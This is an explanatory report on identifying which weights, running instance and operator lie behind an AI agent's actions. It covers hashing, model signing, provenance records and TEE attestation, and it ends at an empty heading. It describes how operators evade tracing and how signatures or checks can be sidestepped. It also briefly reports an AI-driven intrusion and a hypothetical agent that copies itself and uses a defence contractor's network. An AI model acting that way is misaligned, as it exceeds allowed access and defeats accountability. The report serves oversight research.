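# Tracking and attributing running copies of AI models

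## Which weights, which running copy and who is responsible

Tracking and attributing AI models means establishing which model did something, which running copy of it acted, and who is responsible for the result. A model is a set of files containing its weights, the numbers (usually billions of them) that define a trained model. Inference means running those weights to produce outputs, and an instance is one running copy, such as a single chat session. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can act over many steps, for example by sending email, running code or buying things.

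Agents make attribution a practical matter because they act on other people's systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) divides the investigator's task into finding out which system was responsible for a harm and under whose authority it was acting. But "system" covers both the weights and the running copy, and an investigator who treats them as one will make mistakes. It is safer to ask separately which weights ran, which running copy acted, and which person or organisation is responsible for it.

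### Model, instance, operator

The instance is the hardest of these to define. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a context window (the text a model has in front of it) together with the user who started it. One continuous chat session is therefore one instance, and regenerating a reply creates a new one. The paper uses a unit this small because two instances of the same model can behave quite differently. Users may give them different instructions, an attacker may hijack only one, or one may malfunction.

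An instance usually can't be tied to one particular machine. Large services spread their traffic over many identical servers, and successive messages in one conversation may go to different chips. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs*, a law article on liability for agents, that a single conversation can involve data centres on several continents. The philosopher Chalmers takes a compatible view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He holds that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to a thread of conversation memory, not to the abstract model or a piece of hardware.

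Ordinary users don't need these distinctions to chat with a model. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) observes that people who feel able to recognise Anthropic's model Claude from its behaviour may never have separated the model from the conversation, or from the software around both. But an investigator who recognises a style can at best narrow the source to a family of weights.

The operator is the person or organisation that runs an instance. With most capable agents, the operator does not hold the weights. A vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic hosts them, and the operator's software sends requests to the vendor through an account. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the vendor, operator, agent and victim because each has a different piece of the evidence. The victim sees what the agent did, which accounts it used and where its network traffic came from.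 The vendor sees the model calls and the account behind them, but not what the agent then did. Neither can trace the harmful act to the operator's account with the vendor on its own.

Finding the account may not identify the responsible party either, meaning whoever answers for what the instance did. That party need not be the operator. Someone else may have planted instructions on a web page that the agent read. Or one company may run a model for a second company, which modifies it and serves it to a third. Chan and colleagues mention this kind of chain but leave it for later work.

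### Why one answer does not supply the others

A popular hosted model runs as thousands of instances at once for unrelated customers, so an investigator who knows only which weights ran can't rule out any of them. Even one customer can run many instances at once. Arbel and his co-authors cite the model Kimi K2.5, which can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a single task.

Finding the agent also does not establish which weights ran. Srinivasan (2026) describes systems in which a primary agent breaks a request into parts and delegates them to specialised agents, often from different companies. A harmful step may then come from a model that the user has never heard of. Vendors may not see the whole system either. Chan and colleagues describe a user who combines the outputs of two hosted instances in a third system that the user runs, and neither host would detect the combination.

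Arbel and colleagues build their article around an invented case that shows how hard it can be to establish which AI system did something and who is responsible. In 2030 a household's Claude agent spawns seventeen copies of itself to improve the home internet connection, consults a GPT-7 service and sends out a cluster of small Qwen agents, which run on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone may download). Three months later the FBI arrives because one of these systems has been using a defence contractor's network. The logs contain the label "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", which nobody claims, and the Qwen agents no longer exist.

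Even if the label is accurate, it identifies only Anthropic's weights. Prompts to that instance seem to have come both from the household's Alexa device and from an outside network-mapping service, so the person behind it might be in either place or in neither. There is also little reason to trust the label, since any attacker can copy a name into a request, as Chan and colleagues point out. Real logs can be just as unhelpful. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an AI-driven intrusion that left more than 17,000 recorded events but no indication of which model powered it. Five days later, OpenAI said the model was its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

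Locating the hardware that runs a model is not enough to establish who is responsible for a running copy. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, according to InfoQ (2025), and in a statement that Fortune (2026) quotes, the company said it expected significant new capacity from its expanded partnership with Amazon and Google. Someone who traced an agent's model calls to an Amazon data centre would have identified only the company hosting the model. Amazon would be hosting it for Anthropic, which would be serving a customer, who would quite possibly have users of its own.

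User accounts come closer, but they are too coarse to identify a running copy. Chan and colleagues note that accounts only separate one user's activity from another's. The access tokens that programs present to online services usually identify a user or a device, and they cannot be used to track an agent from one service to the next.

### Copies, hashes and signatures

Other industries solved a version of this problem long ago. Each Boeing 747 has a tail number that links it to its maintenance and incident history. Consumer products have serial numbers, which let manufacturers recall faulty batches and help courts decide who is liable. Both systems rely on each object being a single thing in a single place, and they would be of little use if the object could be quickly copied along with its number.

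A perfect copy of a weight file is the same sequence of numbers as the original, so nothing in the file shows which one is the copy. Running instances raise a further difficulty, which Arbel and colleagues call the copying problem. Someone copying an agent can take just the weights, the weights and the standing instructions, or the entire conversation so far. In the last case, two instances share one past and then diverge, and it is unclear which of them, if either, is the original. Arbel and colleagues estimate that starting a new instance is millions of times easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a corporate one.

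A file's contents can be identified by a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the file. SHA-256, a standard method, always gives 64 characters, however long the file. For example, a file containing only the character 1 has a SHA-256 hash that begins 6b86b273. Copying the file to another computer and renaming it doesn't change the hash. Changing the 1 to a 2 produces a hash that begins d4735e3a and has no visible relation to the old one. Hashes work the same way for weight files, which are much larger. An exact copy of a file of several hundred gigabytes has the same hash as the original, and changing one of the billions of numbers in it produces a different hash.

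Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match is very strong evidence that two files have the same contents. It is not evidence of which file came first, who made the copy or who holds it now, because all identical copies have the same hash. Files with different hashes can still contain the same model or nearly the same one. Saving the weights in a different file format changes the hash, and so does altering a single number, although the altered model would behave almost exactly as before.

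A digital signature shows who signed a file. The signer has two linked keys, both long numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. The signer computes the signature from the private key and the file's hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature fits both the key and the hash, and the check fails if someone has changed the file since signing. A statement about a file that its author has signed in this way is called a signed claim. Model signing is when developers sign the weights they release.

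The check shows that the holder of a particular private key signed particular contents, but not who that holder is. On the web, as Chan and colleagues describe, certificate authorities fill this gap by verifying a site owner's identity before issuing a certificate. Signed weights need some equivalent. A harder problem is that the signature can be copied as easily as the file, so a stolen copy of signed weights passes the same check as the developer's own.

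### Weights, outputs and wrong accusations

People with access to the weights (the developer, the vendor or an auditor they let in) can hash the weight file, compare individual numbers and inspect how the model was built. When a vendor hosts the model, nearly every customer and most outside investigators can only send prompts and read the replies. A victim may have only the traces of what an agent did. None of them can compute the hash from this evidence, so they have to infer from the model's behaviour which weights it was running.

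Inferring a model's weights from its outputs is unreliable because outputs also depend on standing instructions and on the hardware and software that run the model. In a 2025 account summarised by InfoQ, Anthropic told its users that it holds its three hardware platforms to strict equivalence standards, but that a fault in the compiler (the software that translates the model's program for Google's chips) had affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The fault did not change the weights, yet a customer who compared replies from before and during those weeks might reasonably have suspected a different model.

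That suspicion would have been a false positive, an innocent case that a test wrongly flags. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent means that a test on 100 innocent cases will wrongly flag one on average. The rate is negligible for hashes but not for evidence from behaviour, where the number of wrong accusations grows with the number of models, sessions or customers that an investigator screens. Chan and colleagues worry about the same error with IDs for agents. If someone else's agent can pass as yours, relying too much on the ID leads to accusations against people who may lack the money or expertise to show what is wrong with it. They advise against treating an ID as sole or conclusive evidence. That seems right for every technique short of an exact match, and even an exact match doesn't show who was holding the file.

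### Operators who cooperate and operators who evade

How well any technique works depends heavily on whether the operator cooperates. A cooperating operator keeps its logs, leaves signatures attached to files, and presents an agent's ID when a service requests one, while an evading operator removes, alters or fakes this identifying evidence. Chocron and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between benign operators, who do not seek the harm their agents cause, and malicious ones, who do. They design different tracing methods for operators who leave the signals alone and those who try to suppress them.

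Arbel and colleagues point out that everyone who creates or uses agents runs some risk of liability, so even people who mean no harm have a reason to prefer that their agents' actions be hard to trace. For judging a technique, it matters whether operators interfere with the evidence, whatever their motives, because a success rate among operators who cooperate is no guide to the rate among those who try to avoid being traced. An operator can also escape some methods without hiding anything. Agents that run entirely on their operator's own machines make no calls to a vendor, so there is no vendor log to search, and Chocron and colleagues exclude such agents from the scope of their method.

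### What accountability needs the answers for

An investigation needs to establish which weights were involved, which copy was running and who is responsible, and several organisations each hold part of that information. Chocron and colleagues concede that existing methods (platform records, financial trails, legal process) are good enough to solve individual incidents, but they point out that every case takes a separate inquiry across several organisations, while agents can produce new incidents faster than people can work through the old ones.

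Holding someone liable for an AI's actions requires identifying the instance that acted. Arbel and colleagues argue that a court cannot assess anyone's negligence until it knows which AI acted and who sent it. They call linking an AI's actions to a human principal "thin" identity, and they think it is insufficient because the human may be insolvent, out of reach or unable to foresee what the agent would do. They want the law to sanction AI agents directly as well, which would require sorting instances into durable units with coherent goals. One can accept the need for thin identity without accepting this much larger undertaking.

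If a model's weights turn out to have a dangerous defect, every copy has it, so a recall must cover them all. A vendor that hosts the only copies can withdraw them itself. Once outsiders have downloaded the weights, a recall requires a list of who holds them, which a hash does not provide.

Shutdown is urgent and requires identifying the specific instance. Chan and colleagues imagine a malfunctioning agent that spams forums and overloads websites. Each site can revoke the agent's access token and perhaps block its internet address, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. The organisation running the model for the user could stop the agent altogether if it could tell from the complaints which of its many instances to stop. It could do this without giving the sites anyone's legal name. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues that individuals and small firms have a legitimate interest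 in withholding their legal names from the platforms their agents use.

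## Signed records of where a model file came from

Someone who downloads a model usually has only the name on the web page to identify it, and anyone can copy a name. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). On 7 May the security firm HiddenLayer found malicious code in a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the attackers had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, including the link to OpenAI's documentation. They added an instruction to run a script, which installed password-stealing software on Windows machines.

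The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks the attackers almost certainly inflated both numbers to make the repository look legitimate, and 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. HiddenLayer gives no count of real victims. Hugging Face removed the repository after the firm reported it.

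Model signing mainly defends against this kind of impersonation. If OpenAI signs its models and a user rejects anything under OpenAI's name that lacks its signature, a copied page won't fool that user.

### Provenance records, ingredient lists and Sigstore

The methods come from software supply-chain security, which deals with everything that can happen to a program between the programmer's source code and the user's computer. In the SolarWinds attack of 2020, intruders hid malicious code in the update process of a network product and got into thousands of companies and the US government. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024), a Google white paper, uses it as an example of an attack before delivery. Checking the vendor's name would not have protected those customers, because the malicious code came through the vendor's own updates.

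A provenance record is a signed claim about how a file was made and from what inputs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of practices for producing a chain of these records that links a finished program back to its source code. The in-toto project provides a common format, in which a statement lists files by their hashes and attaches assertions about them.

A bill of materials lists a product's components. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that a provenance record also covers how those components were put together, and its signature makes later changes detectable. The list is most useful when a component turns out to be faulty. A flaw in Log4j, a small logging component, affected millions of Java applications and devices, and in some cases Log4j was nested as many as twelve layers deep inside other software. For AI, the list also has to include the datasets behind a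 model. CycloneDX and SPDX, two established formats for such lists, both have uses for AI. A company that kept a list for each of its products could quickly find which products contained a defective model.

Hugging Face lets people sign their uploads with GPG, an older system in which each signer looks after a private key for years. Few people sign their uploads, which Chaudhuri and colleagues attribute to the work of managing keys and to slower uploads. A long-lived key can also leak, and whoever gets it can sign anything in its owner's name.

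*Sentry* (2025) describes the main parts of Sigstore, a signing system that removes the need for a long-lived key. The signer logs in with an existing account through OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with" buttons. Sigstore then issues a short-lived certificate that ties the login to a new key, which the signer uses to sign. A public log records the identity and the signature, and entries cannot be removed from it unnoticed. If someone signs with a stolen login, the real owner can find the entry. But the identity in the log is an account or an email address, which may not lead to a person.

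### How to sign a model and check it

A released model is usually a folder containing the weights (often split into several pieces), configuration files, and a tokenizer, which breaks text into the units the model processes. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, June 2025) presents a format in which one signature covers the whole folder. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body.

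The signer's software first hashes each file separately, so that it can process many at once. This matters for large models such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which takes up 131.43 GB in NVIDIA's catalogue. Separate hashes also help users who need only part of a release, since many releases include the same weights in several formats.

The software then writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), explains that the manifest must be in a fixed layout before anyone signs it. Otherwise, two programs could describe the same files differently and get different signatures. OMS uses an in-toto statement as the layout.

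The signer signs only the manifest, which is enough to protect every file it lists. If someone changes one weight, that file's hash no longer matches the manifest. If they also change the manifest to fit, the signature no longer matches. The signature and any certificate needed to check it go in a separate file next to the model, so the model's own files don't change.

Sigstore also records the signing in the public log. OMS doesn't require Sigstore and also accepts company certificates, self-signed certificates and bare keys. A user who receives a bare key has to find out some other way whose it is.

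To check a model, the user's software verifies the signature on the manifest, hashes the files on disk again and compares the results with the listed hashes, all of which must match. For a Sigstore signature, the user also has to enter the identity they expect and the login provider that vouches for it. Checking only that a model is signed gives very little protection. The makers of the fake Privacy Filter could have produced a valid signature with their own account, but they would have needed OpenAI's credentials to sign under OpenAI's identity.

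CoSAI recommends checking straight after download and again just before loading the model into memory, because files can change in between. Users also have to check before running anything else in the folder. In the Privacy Filter case, the harmful file was a script, so checking only the weights would have missed it. CoSAI suggests that sites hosting models could reject uploads containing files not listed in the manifest.

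### Integrity, provenance and property claims

CoSAI sorts the claims a signer can make about a model into three kinds. In an integrity claim, a named signer states that the model has a particular hash. In a provenance claim, the signer states that the model came from a particular process with particular inputs. A generic property claim covers anything else, such as a test score. CoSAI advises first deciding whether to trust the signer, then checking the signature, and only then relying on the claim.

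The three kinds of claim give a user very different amounts of evidence. Anyone with the files can fully test an integrity claim by hashing them. A user can test a property claim if the test is public and they are willing to run it. To test a provenance claim about training, a user would have to repeat the training run with the same data, which hardly anyone outside the developer could do for a large model. The signature on such a claim identifies who made it but doesn't prove that the training happened as described. It is still useful because an auditor who later finds a tainted dataset can look up the models whose developers said they had used it.

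CoSAI recommends that developers sign a model as soon as training ends and again at publication. If they sign only at publication, an insider could alter the weights after training and before signing, and the altered version would carry a valid signature.

In September 2025, CoSAI said that future releases of the OMS tools would support signed provenance claims. At the time, the tools offered only the integrity claim.

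### A base model, a fine-tuned version and a compressed version

Many people run a model that several parties have worked on. For example, one company trains a base model, a second fine-tunes it by training it further on its own data, and a third compresses the result to fit on a laptop. The compression is usually done by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Fine-tuning and compression both change the files' hashes, so the signature from one step does not match the files produced by the next.

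Each maker therefore has to sign its own files and record the hashes of the files it started from. A user can then trace the compressed file back one step at a time, matching the hashes in each record against the previous step's manifest.

| Maker | What it must sign | What is lost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Base developer | A manifest of the base files, and a claim about the training data and process | Later makers can give the hash of the files they used, but nobody has vouched for whose files those were |
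| Fine-tuner | A manifest of the new files, and a claim giving the base model's hash, the added data and the training settings | The compressor's record ends at a hash that nobody has claimed, with no link back to the base model |
| Compressor | A manifest of the compressed file, and a claim giving the fine-tuned model's hash, the settings and the software used | The file people actually run has no record at all, and its hash matches nothing earlier in the chain |

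Without a record, an investigator has to infer a model's ancestry from its weights or behaviour, which is much less certain. The file's name is no help. HiddenLayer linked the fake Privacy Filter to six other malicious repositories, one of which had a name implying, with nothing to support it, that it held a Qwen model trained on reasoning from Claude 4.6 Opus and then compressed.

Compression is the best-studied step in the chain, and its records are poor. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a file format popular for running compressed models on personal computers. Two had no usable weight file. None of the other 198 had published records that would let an outsider repeat the compression and get exactly the same file, because none fully recorded the build environment, which includes details such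 as the compiler and processor type used to build the compression program.

The zero doesn't mean the files are impossible to reproduce. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on metadata alone. Under the looser of two counting rules, 148 of the 198 files had their source weights and other main inputs available. Liu and Tsai also tried to rebuild eight files from four repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. Using only what the model pages disclosed, they reproduced one of the eight. After they supplied one compiler setting and the exact recipe for each part of the model, seven matched on a standard x86 processor.

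Liu and Tsai couldn't exactly reproduce the calibration file that some compressions use, which is made by running the model over sample text to see which weights matter most. When they recomputed one from the same text, none of its 186 entries exactly matched the publisher's values. Compressing the model with their version changed 141 of its 335 parts, so the publisher has to release the calibration file itself and include its hash in the signed record.

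Signing a compressed model file doesn't prove that the compression was faithful, because a dishonest compressor can alter the model and sign the altered file just as validly. Liu and Tsai propose that the compressor sign a record of all its inputs and that independent parties repeat the work and publish whether they got the same file. Ordinary software is far ahead in reproducibility, and the Debian project's tests rebuild over 96 per cent of its packages identically. The gap looks easy to narrow. In Liu and Tsai's main test, one compiler setting made the results identical on the two platforms, and any loss of quality in the compressed model was too small to distinguish from zero. But even an exact rebuild would not expose a source model that was malicious from the start, since a faithful compression would be malicious too.

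### How many models have signatures

NVIDIA is the clearest case of adoption. It has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and it calls itself the first major model hub to offer signing. NVIDIA signs each model just before publication, so the signature does not protect against tampering during training, optimisation or packaging. The catalogue's copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 carries a "signed" badge, and users check the signature with NVIDIA's certificate. A successful check is evidence that NVIDIA published those files, but users rely on NVIDIA for whether they are the files Meta released.

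Google's security team tried a more automatic approach with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which authors upload models as usual and the site uses Sigstore to sign them in the background under their accounts. Only people whom an organisation has authorised can sign on its behalf, so a stranger couldn't publish as Meta. OpenSSF calls the work an experiment, so it isn't adoption on the scale of NVIDIA's.

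Automatic signing has a drawback, which *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) describes for software in general. Authors have less to do when the site signs for them, but users can't detect changes the site made before signing, as they could if the author had signed. CoSAI counts protection against a compromised distributor among the main benefits of model signing. A design like Kaggle's gives up part of that protection but produces far more signatures.

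Schorlemmer and colleagues found that only 20.2 per cent of signatures on Hugging Face were sound, compared with 50.2 per cent on PyPI and 68.5 per cent on Maven, which distribute Python and Java software. These are percentages of the signatures that existed, so they don't show how many models were signed. Signatures on Hugging Face also applied to individual changes in a repository, and signed changes could sit among unsigned ones, so even a sound signature did not cover a whole model. These measurements are old, but there seems to be no newer published count for Hugging Face.

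*Claimed or Attested?* (2026) counted about 5.87 billion individual changes to ordinary software code and found signatures on 17.59 per cent. Only 0.02 per cent of those signatures belonged to the family that includes Sigstore. Such rates depend heavily on automation. In a smaller sample, *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found correct signatures on a third of all changes, but on only 9.65 per cent after excluding bots and changes made through GitHub's website, which GitHub signs automatically.

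Signing rates depend mostly on the site's policy. Schorlemmer and colleagues found near-universal signing at Maven, which requires it, and a decline at PyPI after it stopped encouraging signatures. News of major attacks had no visible effect. If models follow the same pattern, the fake Privacy Filter will increase signing less than a rule at Hugging Face would.

Signatures also do nothing unless someone checks them. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines how programmers use 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security scanner had flagged as unsafe. Public code referred to 3,757 of them. The researchers extracted the recurring patterns from 1,156 Python files and found no check of a model's origin in any of them. People who use flagged models may be less careful than average, so the result can't be generalised to all developers, but it still casts doubt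 on a defence that relies on users to check an identity.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature shows who vouched for a model file. Sigstore also logs the signing, but not downloads or later use of the model, so an investigator who finds signed weights on a server cannot tell from the signature or the log who was running them.

A signed claim can also be false. A developer can sign a statement that it left copyrighted books out of its training data when it had used them, and the signature will still verify. CoSAI accepts this and relies on users to trust a signer less after they discover a false claim. That should work reasonably well for NVIDIA, which has a reputation to lose and will be signing models for years. It works badly for a signer who can open a new account, and the hundreds of apparently fake accounts behind the Privacy Filter repository suggest that accounts are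 easy to open.

A signature can help a developer show that a harmful file was not the one it released. If the developer did release the file, the signature is evidence against the developer. Either way, the signature does not settle whether the developer took reasonable care, so CoSAI goes too far when it argues that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability in case of failures".

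Signing is little help against theft. CoSAI lists protection of intellectual property among the benefits of signing, but its example is about preventing impersonation, since nobody else can pass off a model as the work of a developer that signs everything. A thief has no reason to impersonate the developer. The signature is in a separate file and the model runs without it, so someone who has stolen the weights can leave it behind. A company can refuse to load unsigned models on its own machines, but that policy has no effect on the thief's machines. A missing signature is also not suspicious while so many legitimate models lack one.

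### A proposal to sign outputs as well

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a chain of records that runs from the training data to each reply. Sharif published it in March 2026 as an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is not an IETF standard. Under its own notice, it is valid for at most six months and should be cited only as work in progress. Liu and Tsai list a second version, dated 26 August 2026, and describe it as an individual submission.

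The March version has five linked records, each containing the hash of the one before. The first covers the training data. The developer hashes every document, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until one remains. This lets the developer later prove that a particular document was in the collection without revealing the others. The second record covers the weights, and the third, where needed, covers the compressed version. Fine-tuning has no separate record. The fourth ties a signing key to a particular deployment of the model, and the vendor uses that key to sign every reply. The signed data include the time and hashes of the reply, the prompt and the weights.

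The signed replies would be the main gain for attribution. A customer who kept one could show which deployment produced it, and the vendor could not plausibly deny this. But the signed data have no field for the customer, so an outsider would still need the vendor's logs to find the account. Also, only the sender of the request receives the signature. If an agent uses the reply to write a fraudulent email, the victim gets the email without the signature unless the agent's operator chooses to include it.

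Liu and Tsai find weaknesses in the compression record. The record includes limits on how far each layer may differ from the original, but they have shown that small, well-chosen changes can stay below this kind of threshold. The record also includes a hash of the compression program, which identifies the program but does not contain enough information for someone on another type of machine to rebuild it.

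The chain assumes that the vendor loaded the weights whose hash it signs. A vendor could secretly switch to a cheaper model and keep signing replies with the old hash. Sharif's deployment record has a field for evidence signed by the processor, so that customers would not have to trust the vendor about which weights it loaded.

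## Remote attestation of a running model, and its limits

The evidence Sharif has in mind is remote attestation, in which a processor signs a statement of which software it has loaded, and someone elsewhere checks the signature and the statement. This requires a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor designed to prevent the machine's owner from reading or changing the code and data inside it. The owner still controls the rest of the machine, including the operating system. Early TEEs had room only for small programs. Newer ones, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, can hold a whole virtual machine, including the software that runs a language model.

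An attestation describes one machine at one time, so it is closer to what an investigator of a running copy needs than a developer's signature, which travels with the weight file.

### One exchange, from question to verdict

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, describe the basic exchange. A verifier who wants to know what a distant machine is running sends it a fresh random number. The TEE hashes the software it has loaded to produce a measurement. The processor then uses a hardware-protected private key to sign the measurement and random number together. The verifier checks the signature, confirms that the random number matches the one they sent, and compares the measurement with the expected software's hash, called the reference value.

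The random number stops an operator from replaying an old answer. The signature counts as evidence because the chip maker certifies the keys of its genuine processors. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that verifiers can compute the reference value themselves if the software is public, either by hashing the published program or by building it from source (provided the build gives the same file every time). If the software is secret, they have to rely on the value its developer gives them.

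So far the exchange covers the program that serves the model but not the weights, which are usually in a separate file that the program loads after it starts. Imamura describes a way to include them. The server program, which is public, hashes the weights as it loads them and puts the hash in the report that the processor signs. The verifier has already checked the server program, so they have reason to trust the hash.

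Suppose the earlier file containing only the character 1 is a model's entire weight file. A customer rents a server that should be running this model. The weights and the server program are both public, so the customer has already hashed them and knows the weight hash should begin with 6b86b273.

The customer's software sends a random number to the server. The server program passes this number and the weight hash to the processor, which adds its measurement of the server program, signs everything and sends it back. The customer now makes four checks:

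1. The signature fits a certificate that leads back to the chip maker, and the maker has not revoked it.
2. The random number is the one the customer just sent.
3. The measurement matches the customer's own hash of the server program.
4. The weight hash begins 6b86b273 and matches in the remaining characters too.

If all four succeed, the verdict is that a genuine TEE has loaded this server program and these weights.

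An operator who tries to pass off a different model should fail at least one check. If the operator loads a file containing 2, the weight hash will begin d4735e3a. If the operator edits the server program so that it always reports the old weight hash, the program's own measurement will change. An answer reused from last week will contain the wrong random number, and a computer without a TEE has no key that the chip maker has certified.

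Duddu and He also attest to single replies. The processor signs a hash that covers the operator's standing instructions, the input, the model and the reply. Anyone who has the reply, and either the other items or trustworthy hashes of them, can check that this model gave this reply to this input. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that includes a similar record and starts a fresh TEE for each user session. An attestation from such a TEE applies to one session, which is very nearly an instance as Chan and colleagues define it, but the attestation doesn't identify the user.

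### What it costs

Schnabl and colleagues designed a way for a developer to prove that a model had taken a particular safety test, without showing the auditor the weights or seeing the auditor's questions. In an optional first stage, the developer compresses the model inside a TEE, which attests to the hashes of the original and compressed versions. In the second stage, the developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to a TEE, which runs the test and attests to the result and to hashes of the weights, test code and test data. This attestation goes into a public log. In the third stage, a TEE serves the model to users after checking that the weights it has loaded match the hash in the log.

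Liu and Tsai propose attesting the compression so that people can check it without repeating it, but users still have to trust the TEE and the compression program.

The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight. It used Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of an isolated environment, which had no access to a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks through the model in the enclave, on an ordinary CPU server, and on a GPU, where the model was uncompressed. Prices and speeds are for tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

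| | Enclave | Ordinary CPU | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on a general knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 48 times as much as the GPU and 2.2 times as much as the ordinary CPU. Schnabl and colleagues put the enclave's cost at 21.7 times the GPU's, but that is the ratio for the ordinary CPU ($2.61 to $0.12). At these speeds, a 500-token reply would take four and a half minutes in the enclave and two and a half seconds on the GPU. The enclave is too slow and expensive for a commercial chatbot, though it might do for a short audit.

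Nearly all of this overhead comes from running without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected that a suitable GPU could reduce it to about five times. Duddu and He used such a GPU and got much better results than that. Their system lets several parties who don't trust each other have a model work on their private data, for example to find what their confidential lists have in common. It ran on an Intel processor with TDX and a single NVIDIA H100, and they tested it with Ministral-8B, Gemma-2-9B and OLMo-2-7B.

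The system hashes the weights once, at startup, which took 58 to 65 seconds depending on the model. After that, hardware attestation added 0.02 to 0.18 per cent to the running time. These percentages are small partly because the rest of the system is slow. Writing an answer takes 2 or 3 seconds, and a second model takes another 8.6 seconds to check it for leaks. But the added time is also small in absolute terms, at 6 to 11 milliseconds per party in the list-comparison task.

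Duddu and He reduce the overhead of attestation further in two ways. The first is to combine the records of several parties into one hash, much as Sharif does with training documents, so that one hardware signature covers them all. The second is to have the TEE make its own signing key, which the hardware attests to once and the TEE uses from then on. This cut the overhead by a factor of 13 to 24 compared with a hardware attestation each time. None of this includes the overhead of running a model inside a TEE, which Duddu and He, citing earlier benchmarks, put below 7 per cent.

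Overhead therefore looks like a poor reason not to attest, at least for small models. Duddu and He chose models of this size so that everything would fit on one GPU, and neither they nor Schnabl and colleagues tested a model that needs several. Hashing time grows with model size, so at the rate Duddu and He measured for Ministral-8B, a model fifty times as large would take about 49 minutes to hash. Model signing already avoids this delay by hashing many files at once.

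### NVIDIA's GPUs and the services on sale

Large models run mostly on GPUs, so attestation that covers only the CPU would be of little use for them. NVIDIA added support for confidential computing, which means computing inside TEEs, with its Hopper generation of chips, including the H100. Imamura lists the Blackwell and Rubin generations as also supporting it.

Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) explain in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that, for confidential computing, the GPU has to work with a CPU that has its own TEE, such as TDX or SEV-SNP. Data passing between the two chips goes through memory that the machine's owner can read, so the sending chip encrypts it first. Inside the GPU, the data is unencrypted, and access controls keep the owner out.

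The GPU produces its own attestation, with 64 records containing hashes of its firmware and settings. Software in the CPU's TEE checks the signature, uses an NVIDIA service to check whether any of the certificates have been revoked, downloads NVIDIA's reference values and compares them with the records. A successful check is evidence that the GPU is a genuine NVIDIA chip with approved firmware and the right security settings. Gu and colleagues do not describe the GPU as measuring the weights. Its attestation alone therefore gives no information about which model it is running, and the weight hash has to come from the server program in the CPU's TEE.

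When Gu and colleagues examined the H100, NVIDIA had disabled the feature for groups of GPUs working together. A year later, Duddu and He wrote that operators can connect several GPUs for larger models, but they gave no measurements.

The large vendors have most of the components for attested inference but don't offer it for their hosted models. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, examined the documentation of Google, Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI for twenty ways of governing AI models in use, including attested inference. Google rents out virtual machines with TEEs and runs an attestation service, but customers who send prompts to Gemini through its Vertex AI platform get no attestation. Amazon has Nitro Enclaves, but its model service, Bedrock, doesn't offer attested inference either. Anthropic and OpenAI document nothing of the kind. A customer can therefore rent a TEE, load an open-weight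 model and get attestation for it, but can't get the same evidence about Claude or GPT.

The closest thing to attested inference that Ansari found is a signature that Anthropic and Google attach to a model's reasoning, so their own systems can recognise the reasoning when a customer sends it back. The signature comes from the vendor, not the hardware, and outsiders can't use it to establish which weights produced the text. Ansari estimates that attested inference is two or three years from deployment and attributes the delay to vendors' product decisions, since the technology already exists. That seems fair, though there is some doubt about the very largest models.

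Smaller companies have gone further. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of Ritual (a blockchain company that uses TEEs), discusses two of their services. Phala Cloud rents out TEEs with GPUs, and Ritual is one of its customers. Darkbloom, from Eigen Labs, runs models on people's Macs and relies on Apple's device attestation system. But Darkbloom isolates the model through the Mac's operating system, without the encrypted memory of a server TEE, and the post describes this as a much weaker barrier.

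### Trust in the chip maker

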